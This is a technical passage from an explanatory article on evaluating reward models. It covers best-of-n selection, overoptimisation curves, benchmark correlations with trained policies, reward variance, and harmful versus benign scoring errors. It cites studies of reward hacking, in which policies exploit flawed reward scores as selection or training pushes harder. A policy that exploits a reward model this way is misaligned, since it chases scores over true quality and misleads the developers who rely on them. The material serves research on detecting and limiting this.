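The researchers also checked whether a test predicts better when its responses come from the policy that the reward model will serve, using responses from four language models, one at a time. For best-of-n sampling, the policy's own responses gave the lowest correlation, 0.644, and Vicuna 7B's gave the highest, 0.703. The margins of these two figures overlap, so the order means little. For PPO, the policy's own responses gave the highest correlation, 0.648. That was clearly better than Vicuna 7B's 0.527, but its margin overlaps with those of the other two models.

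RewardBench's original pairs, which mix responses from many sources, gave 0.753 for best-of-n sampling, higher than the figures for all four models and for every measure based on five responses. Responses that differ in a clear and relevant way may be more useful in a test than a larger number of ordinary ones.

Best-of-n results were easiest to predict from pairs with a middling chosen response and a poor rejected one, while PPO results were easiest to predict from pairs with a very good chosen response and a middling rejected one. The researchers explain that PPO pushes the policy further towards responses that the ground truth ranks highly, so mistakes among very good responses matter more. The RMB items whose chosen response is only fairly good resemble the pairs that best predicted best-of-n results.

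These results are a limited guide to whose responses to use, because all ten reward models had the same starting point and the same training data apart from the reversed labels, and one of them always served as the ground truth. They probably had many of the same stylistic biases. If they all gave higher scores to the fluent answers of a particular language model, the ground truth would too, and the preference wouldn't count as a mistake. With reward models from different developers and people as the judges, mixed responses could cause errors that this experiment can't detect.

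### When better selection lowers the benchmark score

Li and colleagues found a case in which benchmark scores did not predict how well reward models selected answers. They tested their own reward models, which were trained on edited captions. The policies were two vision-language models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 2,500 prompts, which were either caption requests or questions about images.

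A reward model's rank on the benchmarks did not predict its rank in best-of-n sampling. Reward models with similar scores could also have different abilities. Two that were trained on separate halves of the edited captions had similar benchmark accuracy, but one was 6.4 points better at judging hallucinations (claims about things that aren't in the image).

In another experiment, Li and colleagues used inexpensive automatic checks to label the policy's own responses, then retrained a reward model on them. The captions selected by the retrained model had a hallucination rate 5.1 points below the policies' usual rate. However, the model's score fell on every reward benchmark, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have kept the earlier version.

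A very low score still indicated a problem. When the researchers trained a reward model to prefer human captions to the policy's captions, it scored 36% on one benchmark, which is worse than guessing. It then picked the caption with more hallucinations in every best-of-n test. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which generative judges' scores on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for images and text, correlated above 0.9 with their best-of-n accuracy on a set of difficult exam questions.

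These benchmarks measure accuracy on pairs, so the failure is not evidence against the best-of-n format. But there is little reason to think that adding more rejected responses of the same kind would have prevented it. The retrained reward model had learned to recognise the mistakes its policy makes, which adds little to its score on a benchmark made up mostly of other mistakes.

This may also explain why using the policy's own responses did not especially help predict best-of-n results in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. The paper's reward models differed in how many wrong labels they were trained on, and almost any set of responses can reveal such a general difference. Li and colleagues, by contrast, compared reward models that had learned to detect different things. To compare models like these, a test has to include the errors that the policy is likely to make, whether it presents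 responses in pairs or in larger sets.

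## From four candidates to hundreds

Some of a policy's errors are so rare that a small set of candidates seldom includes them. Suppose that a policy answers correctly half the time, and that one response in a hundred is a wrong answer with a flaw, such as an invented citation, that makes the reward model score it above all unflawed responses. Otherwise, the reward model always ranks right answers above wrong ones. If the responses are independent, a set of n includes at least one flawed response with probability 1 − 0.99^n. Best-of-n sampling returns a right answer when the set has no flawed response and at least one right one, which has probability 0.99^n − 0.49^n.

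| Candidates (n) | Sets with a flawed response | Selected answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% |
| 4 | 4% | 90% |
| 6 | 6% | 93% |
| 16 | 15% | 85% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

The results are best with six candidates. With 69 or more, users would do better with a single response picked at random.

The flaw would hardly affect a four-candidate test. If the rejected responses were wrong answers from this policy, one in fifty would be flawed, and the reward model would pass 94% of the items. Another reward model might also score 94% because of ordinary errors, yet its selections could keep improving as n grew. Adding items would make the scores more precise but would not distinguish the two models, although anyone who read the failed items would soon notice the flaw. If the rejected responses came from other language models, the flaw might not appear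 at all.

### Overoptimisation and distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this kind of decline, which they call overoptimisation. Developers had often noticed it, but measuring it with human labels would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. As n increased, the ground truth score of the responses selected by the smaller models first rose and then fell.

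To measure how strongly best-of-n sampling selects, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of returned responses has moved from the policy's own:

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the distance is in nats. To derive the formula, let u be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For a random response, every u between 0 and 1 is equally likely, but the winner's u has a density of n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over winners gives the distance.

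The formula is exact if the policy never repeats a response and no two responses get the same score. Otherwise it gives an upper bound, because choosing between identical or tied responses changes the output less. For example, suppose a policy produces only two responses, with equal probability. With four samples, the system returns the higher-scoring one 15 times out of 16. The true distance is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. With 256 samples, the true distance is only 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 4.55. Long responses seldom repeat word for word, so the formula is usually close for them.

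Gao and colleagues found that one curve fitted their best-of-n results well:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the distance, α and β depend on the reward model, and the gain is in standard deviations of the ground truth score. The gain is largest when d equals α/(2β). The table compares two invented reward models, A with α = 1 and β = 0.25, and B with α = 1.1 and β = 0.4.

| Candidates (n) | Distance (nats) | Gain with A | Gain with B |
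|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 | −0.52 |

With four candidates, A and B give nearly equal gains, but with 256 the gain from A is almost twice the gain from B. Measurements at several larger values of n can determine both α and β, unlike a single measurement at n = 4, and they may support some extrapolation. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

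Ordinary tests may be enough to compare closely related reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons did about equally well at n = 1,000, regardless of size or amount of training data, but those models all learned from the same ground truth. Training methods can also make a difference. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard Bradley-Terry model was overoptimised in a best-of-n test, while the paper's own design stayed in line with the ground truth.

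Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and developers have M comparisons to learn from. If K is the distance and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

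gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Drawing more candidates raises the limit while K is the smaller term. After that, only more data raises it. If p is 1%, the two terms are equal at about 56 candidates with 1,000 comparisons, and at about 5,400 candidates with 100,000. These figures only illustrate the rule, because the calculation assumes that the quality of each response is independent, whereas a real reward model can learn about one response from similar ones. The predicted form still fitted well (R² of 97% to 99%) in experiments that used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. A benchmark score does not directly measure M, but the developers of a reward model know it without a test.

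### Thirty-two responses from one model

Frick and colleagues' sets of 32 labelled responses are part of a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which measures selection among more than four candidates. The prompts come from five tests with checkable answers: MATH, IFEval, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (science) and MBPP-Plus (programming). Four language models (Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 prompts per test, and each set contains responses from only one model.

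The researchers mostly kept prompts on which between 10% and 90% of the responses were right. This filter removes very easy prompts and hard multiple-choice questions that a model occasionally guesses correctly after nonsensical reasoning. The final collection has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 responses.

For each reward model, they calculate a best-of-k curve, where k is the number of candidates. Let S_k be a random selection of k responses from the 32, r(s) the reward model's score for response s, and g(s) its correctness, 1 or 0. The curve is

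V(k) = E[ g( argmax r(s) ) ]

where the argmax is the response in S_k with the highest score, and k runs from 1 to 32.

A smaller example shows the calculation. Suppose there are only five responses, ranked from highest score to lowest as wrong, right, right, wrong and wrong. With k = 2 there are ten possible pairs. The top response is in four of them and always has the higher score, so the reward model selects a wrong answer in those four. Of the other six pairs, five contain at least one right answer, and the reward model selects a right answer each time.

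| k | Selected answer is right | A right answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% |

Frick and colleagues summarise each curve with three numbers:

- The maximum achieved performance is the highest point on the curve, here 50%.
- The end score is the value at the largest k, here 0%.
- The error with respect to ground truth is the average over k of E[(g(selected) − max g(s))²]. Since correctness is 0 or 1, this is how often the reward model picks a wrong answer when a right one is available. Here the values are 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, which average 50%.

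The maximum alone would conceal the decline, but comparing it with the end score reveals it.

On MBPP-Plus, the curves of many reward models turn downward. Frick and colleagues also made pairs of right and wrong responses from the same sets, because generative judges can't easily compare 32 responses at once. InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the right program in only 44% of the MBPP-Plus pairs, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in 49%, although they averaged 60% and 61% across the five tests. Pairs were therefore enough to show that these two reward models were weak at programming, provided that someone looked at the programming results separately.

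The researchers chose 32 partly to limit cost and partly because it produces a distance similar to that of PPO training. Similar distances don't mean equally strong optimisation, however. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n sampling did for the same effect. (Frick and colleagues also trained language models with nine of the reward models.)

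### Quality among the highest scores

The five-response example declines because its highest-scoring response is wrong. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this observation into a general rule. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses that score above a share u of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Then the average quality of the selected response is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n × u^(n−1) du

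with u running from 0 to 1. With four candidates, half of all winners come from above the 84th percentile of scores. With 64 candidates the figure is about the 99th percentile, and with 256 it is the 99.7th. The researchers prove that results can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that over some range higher scores go with lower quality.

They also calculate how little a difference among the top scores can affect results when n is small. Suppose two reward models have the same Q except among the top 1% of scores. If quality runs from 0 to 1, their results can differ by at most 1 − 0.99^n, which is 0.04 with four candidates and 0.92 with 256. These are the same figures as for the flawed responses in the opening example.

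How Q changes at the top depends on the reward model's errors. Suppose again that each score equals the true quality plus an independent error. An extreme score can then come from high quality or from a large error. If the errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that high quality becomes the better explanation, and adding candidates always helps.

Other error distributions limit the benefit of adding candidates. Under a Laplace distribution, the probability of an error falls by a constant factor with each extra unit of size. If right answers have a quality of 1 and wrong ones 0, the policy is right half the time, and the errors have a scale of 1, an extreme score multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, so accuracy levels off at 73% however many candidates are added. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t errors, an error of 101 can be nearly as likely as one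 of 100. The highest scores then carry almost no information about quality, and accuracy eventually returns to 50%.

Even normally distributed errors can do harm if they are larger for bad responses, because the worst responses then receive the most extreme scores. In one such simulation by Gui and colleagues, results declined as n grew even though the reward model's ranking accuracy was 83%. In other simulations, the errors followed a heavy-tailed t distribution. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, results began to decline before n reached 512. With 30, they were still improving at 512, although in theory they must eventually fall. Testing with a pool of responses can therefore show how results change up to the size of the pool, but not whether the trend continues beyond it.

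Gui and colleagues build on three recent papers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the mathematics and studies results that rise to a single peak and then fall. Here too, whether a larger n helps depends on Q. A fixed test could estimate Q near the top only if it had many labelled responses per prompt from the relevant policy.

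*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) also considers coverage, which is roughly how much probability the policy gives to good responses. Coverage depends on the policy, so a benchmark made of other models' responses can't measure it. Huang and colleagues propose a rule that is more pessimistic than always returning the top-scoring response and doesn't get worse as n grows.

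The third paper, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu and colleagues, 2026), uses how the highest scores are distributed to decide how pessimistic the rule should be. This requires no labels, but far more than four scores per prompt. The scores alone may also be misleading. When Gui and colleagues tried a simple measure of how spread out the top scores were, it predicted declines worse than guessing. They didn't test *Best-of-Tails* itself.

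Declines were uncommon on real responses. Gui and colleagues had a language model write 256 answers to each problem in two maths collections, MATH-500 and GSM8K. None of the four reward models showed a clear decline when scoring the question and answer together, but one did when scoring MATH-500 answers without the questions. Its results peaked at four candidates and were 6.0 percentage points lower at 256, though a change in the chat format may have contributed.

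The researchers also reanalysed PPE, with 13 reward models on each of its five tests. In six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP-Plus, the four highest-scoring responses out of 32 were right less often than the average response. Eurus-RM-7B did best with two candidates and lost 5.9 points by 32. Starling-RM-7B, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did worse than random selection even with two candidates, and by 32 they had lost 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points, respectively.

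These results weaken the case for testing every reward model with hundreds of candidates. The harm on programming tasks began at such small n that a small test could have revealed it, given the right prompts and the policy's own responses. Gui and colleagues also found that quality among the top-scoring responses and ordinary ranking accuracy predicted about equally well where a limit on n would help, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.983 and 0.972. But a limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 cases, and a set of 32 responses will usually miss a flaw that appears once in a hundred.

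### Small samples and the cost of labels

A developer who draws only 4 to 16 responses may reasonably care little about results at 256. If quality follows a normal distribution, even a perfect reward model raises it by only about 1.0 standard deviation with four candidates, 1.8 with 16 and 2.8 with 256. Going from 16 to 256 adds one standard deviation but requires generating sixteen times as many responses. In the opening example, selection from 16 candidates was still right 85% of the time.

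There seems to be little public evidence on how many responses deployed systems usually draw. Malik and colleagues used 16, while Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical for rejection sampling. Even when n is small, a benchmark's candidates may differ from the policy's, and the programming results show that a reward model can do harm with only two candidates.

The work of labelling is another reason to keep sets small. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, so 256 responses to each would mean labelling 477,440 responses. Automatic checks can label responses to maths and programming prompts, but not responses to open-ended requests.

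Measuring best-of-256 sampling requires far fewer judgements than that, because only the selected response matters. With 500 prompts, a developer could judge the responses that a reward model selects from the first 4, 16, 64 and 256 for each prompt, which takes at most 2,000 judgements per reward model. A different reward model may select different responses, which would need new judgements. This is manageable for comparing a few shortlisted models, but for a public benchmark with more than 64 reward models whose selections rarely overlapped, labelling all 128,000 responses once would take fewer judgements.

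## Do scores predict training results?

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, so a reward model's mistake gives the user one worse answer. In training, the policy learns from the scores, so a mistake that the reward model keeps making can affect every later answer. To test whether benchmark scores predict training results, researchers have to train a separate policy with each reward model, so the main experiments each cover fewer than 20 reward models.

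### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human votes to judge the trained policies. They picked nine popular, general-purpose reward models with high RewardBench scores, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each reward model's scores to build a separate set of DPO pairs. The chosen response was the highest-scoring one. For the rejected response, they drew a rank at random for each prompt and used it for all nine reward models. If the draw was 9, for example, they used each reward model's ninth-placed response.

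The researchers trained one copy of the policy on each set and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on these nine policies and three unmodified Llama models. The table compares the Arena scores with each reward model's average accuracy on PPE's pairs of correct and incorrect responses.

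| Reward model used for training | Accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs | Arena score of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (policy before training) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
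| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Each Arena score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. Four reward models clearly improved the policy, ArmoRM probably did, and the other four made little difference. Even with the largest gain, 38 points, the trained policy would win only about 55% of votes against the original.

The accuracies and Arena scores in the table have a Pearson correlation of 0.60, but this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, which came first on both. InternLM2-20B-Reward was slightly more accurate than the 7B version, but the policy trained with it scored 31 points lower.

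PPE also includes 16,038 pairs labelled by Chatbot Arena visitors, and accuracy on these was the best predictor of the final scores. On the correctness tasks, pairwise accuracy and the area under the ROC curve predicted the final scores better than summaries of the best-of-k curves did. Measures of how well a reward model ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with the final scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that this is because training depends on many individual comparisons, and an overall ranking of models averages them together. For these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the final scores.

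The best-of-k summaries were surprisingly weak predictors of training results, given that every chosen response was the winner among 16 candidates. One possible reason is that each DPO pair also has a rejected response, often from far down the ranking, and the best-of-k summaries ignore the order of the losing candidates.

Frick and colleagues offer a different explanation. DPO in this experiment was off-policy, meaning that the policy generated all the responses before training began, and the reward model scored them only once. The policy therefore couldn't receive high scores for new kinds of bad response during training. With PPO, the reward model scores new responses throughout training, so the researchers think the best-of-k summaries might be more useful there, though their experiment can't test this.

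The researchers report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the outcome of training. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared dozens of combinations of measure and task, and the highest correlation among so many tends to overstate the true one. Chatbot Arena supplied the benchmark's preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes, so the benchmark matched this use unusually closely.

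### A plateau and a sharp drop

Malik and colleagues tested PPO with 17 of their own reward models, starting from the same weak policy they had used for best-of-n sampling. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine standard tasks before training. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a version trained with DPO on the preference data also used to train many of these reward models, averaged 60.3.

The worst reward models on RewardBench 2 also gave poor results in training. Among reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5, however, the score made little difference to the trained policy. Most produced policies about as good as the DPO version, and the best policy was slightly better. These results may slightly understate the differences between policies, because the researchers took the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) from several settings for each reward model. A policy that improved and then deteriorated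 was therefore still judged at its peak.

Some reward models with good scores fell well below this plateau. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell furthest and often failed to improve the policy at all. The policy and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in that later training, so even this degree of mismatch was enough to lower results. Results also dropped when a reward model was trained only on the Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy did not close the gap for the mismatched reward models.

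These reward models had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among this policy's responses. An inability to rank the starting policy's responses therefore can't by itself explain their failure in training. They may have been less accurate on responses that emerged later in training, or their scores may have been a poor training signal in some other way. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations. It also leaves out reward models from unrelated families, because all 17 had to split text into tokens the same way as the policy.

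Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use its checkpoint. A developer would train a new reward model with the same data and settings, but start from a model in the policy's own lineage. Their results give this advice some support. They trained reward models from five of the smaller starting models on the Tulu preference data, the Skywork preference data and both combined, and the combined data gave the highest average RewardBench 2 score every time. The best reward model from the Tulu policy scored 68.2 with the combined data, while the best one from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8. A developer training the Tulu policy would probably still do better with the lower-scoring reward model.

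The advice is harder to follow when the maker of a reward model has not released its training data. Some recipes also depend on the starting model. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did especially well on maths whichever preference data they were trained on, so the same data may not make another model as good at maths.

### Why identical rankings can give different training results

A best-of-n test uses only the order of the scores, but policy-gradient training also uses the distances between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures these distances by the reward variance, which is the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. If y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy, then

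reward variance = ½ × E[ (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))² ]

Suppose a policy gives four responses, A to D, with a probability of almost 25% each, and very rarely produces gibberish, E. A is the best response and E is the worst. Two reward models give the following scores.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide reward model | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Narrow reward model | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.000125 |

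Both reward models rank the responses perfectly, so they pass every possible best-of-n item and return the same answers in best-of-n sampling. Their scores cover the same range, from 0 to 0.9, but most of the narrow reward model's range separates gibberish from everything else.

In the simplest version of policy-gradient training, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, which determines its probability. A small training step changes the logit in proportion to

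probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

For A, this is 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.075 with the wide reward model, and 0.25 × (0.90 − 0.885) = 0.00375 with the narrow one. If the logits change by these amounts, the probability of A rises from 25% to 26.9% with the wide model and to 25.1% with the narrow one. The gaps between A, B, C and D are all 20 times smaller with the narrow model, so training takes about 20 times as many steps to make the same progress.

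The paper's Theorem 1 shows that, in general, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance is 400 times smaller with the narrow reward model, so this lower limit is about 7.4 times higher. The main idea of the proof is that a small variance makes the gradient small. It also keeps the gradient's rate of change small, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

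Theorem 2 applies this to accuracy. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes true quality rise as slowly as one likes, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it rise quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than all the others, so training moves the policy towards that response. If it ranks the best of 1,000 possible responses first and reverses the order of the rest, its pairwise accuracy is only 0.2%.

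The second half of this theorem is less of a problem for best-of-n classification than for pairwise accuracy. If every test item included the best response as the chosen one, this reward model would score 100%, because the test doesn't measure how it ranks the rejected responses. The first half applies equally to both tests, as the narrow reward model shows.

The theorem proves that such reward models exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate logit for every response, whereas a language model shares its parameters between responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* therefore includes experiments with ordinary language models. The researchers used a reward model called ArmoRM as the ground truth and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed version had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only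 0.111. When used to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, it raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models with variances of up to 0.630.

For about the first two passes through the data, training with one imperfect reward model worked better than training with the ground truth, which had a variance of 0.256. This advantage disappeared with longer training, as true quality under the imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

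After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 for accuracy on other models' responses. These negative figures partly reflect the deliberately compressed reward model, and the researchers note that accuracy doesn't always correlate negatively with results. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. High variance alone is not enough. In a second experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, but because it was inaccurate, it did not produce the largest gains in true quality.

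Multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the pattern of results in the researchers' preliminary experiments. In the example, multiplying the narrow reward model's scores by 20 would remove its disadvantage, as would the rescaling step in GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores for each prompt. But real scores contain errors, and training estimates the gradient from a few samples. If the useful differences between scores are tiny, noise may exceed them, and rescaling increases both.

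Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's typical responses but give another's nearly equal scores. Theorem 3 shows that the better of two reward models for one starting policy can be the worse for another, even if both policies start with the same average quality. Low variance might therefore explain some of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found, but they don't report the variance of their reward models.

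### Errors that do no harm

Shang and colleagues divide wrong scores into three kinds and show that some wrong scores have little effect on policy-gradient training, while others speed it up.

- **Harmful errors** include the familiar case in which a bad response gets the highest score. A moderately high score for a bad response can also do harm if the policy produces that response often, because training may concentrate on it for a long time before moving on.
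- **Benign errors** have almost no effect. The response may score below the policy's average, so that training doesn't generally make it more likely, or the policy may almost never produce it.
- **Beneficial errors** give a low score to a mediocre response that would otherwise distract the policy from a better one.

One of their simulations shows how an error can help. The policy has a 5% chance of producing the best response, whose true reward is 1, and a 50% chance of producing a mediocre one with a reward of 0.8. Three bad responses, with rewards of −1, share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0.

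By the same formula, the first step changes the best response's logit in proportion to 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre response's in proportion to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The mediocre response gains eight times as much because the policy produces it ten times as often. Its probability soon approaches 100%, so the policy rarely produces the best response and training has few chances to reinforce it.

If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.9. The change for the best response is 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, and the change for the mediocre response is 0.5 × (−0.1) = −0.05, so the policy moves directly towards the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof again covers a simplified policy with one prompt and exact gradients.

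If a benchmark item had the mediocre response as the chosen one and a bad response as the rejected one, this reward model's tied scores would count as a failure. But the error helps only if the policy can find the better response. A policy that never produced the better response would have lost the mediocre one, its best available answer.

Developers don't know the ground truth reward, so they can't sort all errors into these categories. Harm-aware accuracy, introduced earlier, doesn't penalise one type of error that is easy to recognise, in which every rejected response scores below the average for the policy's own responses. The researchers estimated this average from ten responses per prompt. They also tried a version that gave more weight to items whose responses the policy was likely to produce, but this didn't consistently help.

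Harm-aware accuracy can't be lower than ordinary accuracy, because it only turns failures into passes. A possible weakness is that a reward model can pass most items without ranking the stored responses correctly if the policy's responses generally score above them. Those passes might be justified if the policy's responses really are better, but the reward model might also just be rewarding their style.

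Shang and colleagues trained four policies of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method that, like GRPO, compares several responses to the same prompt, and again took ArmoRM as the ground truth. On preference pairs from the training prompts, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did and led to a better choice of reward model. But no version of accuracy reached a Spearman correlation of 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the trained policies instead.

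The researchers then calculated accuracy on RewardBench 2. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain in true quality, and choosing the most accurate reward model missed much of the improvement the best one could have achieved. The researchers attribute this to the difference between the benchmark's prompts and those used in training.

This is the most direct evidence against using a best-of-n benchmark to choose a reward model for training, but it has limits. The researchers left out the Ties items and replaced the benchmark's labels with ArmoRM's preferences. If ArmoRM gives the higher score to a fluent answer with a factual error, a reward model that marks the answer down for the error loses a point, and a policy that learns to avoid such errors may also score lower. The result therefore doesn't show that the official scores correlate negatively with human judgments of quality. The 13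 reward models also came from several model families, so most didn't share a lineage with the policy. Malik and colleagues' findings suggest that this alone could have weakened the correlation.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found a much higher correlation under PPO, 0.610. This may also be partly because its ten reward models were all trained from the same starting model.

### Choosing a reward model for training

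Best-of-n classification is most useful here for ruling out poor reward models and comparing recipes. A developer who trains several reward models from the same starting model can use the test to see whether new data or settings helped, and where. A very low score is a good reason to reject one of them. But if two acceptable reward models come from different starting models, the difference in their scores barely helps predict which will train a better policy.

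The same researchers propose or suggest several other measurements, most of which involve the policy.

| Measurement | What it requires | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score across categories of prompt | An existing benchmark | A weak area that training could exploit |
| Accuracy on the training prompts and the policy's own responses | New responses and labels | Errors that a general benchmark misses |
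| Reward variance | New responses, but no labels | Scores too close together for efficient training |
| Harm-aware accuracy | New responses and existing labelled ones | Wrong rankings that are more likely to matter in training |
| End score of a best-of-k curve | Many labelled responses per prompt | Overoptimisation |

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted Arena scores better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. This result came from the same nine reward models, so it needs confirmation, but it is a reason to look at the separate parts of a benchmark before the overall score, and doing so requires no extra testing.

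Reward variance also takes little compute to measure. Developers can generate ten responses to each of 500 prompts and have every candidate reward model score the same 5,000 responses. These responses also supply the averages needed for harm-aware accuracy. To compare variances, developers first need to put the reward models on a common scale, because doubling all of a model's scores quadruples its variance. No minimum variance has been established. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* averages variance with accuracy, but the result depends on the scale chosen.

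None of these measurements has proved reliable enough to replace a trial run. A developer could use them to narrow a long list of reward models to two or three, then train a policy with each. Shang and colleagues suspect that any measure based only on rankings has a limited ability to predict training results, because a ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another.
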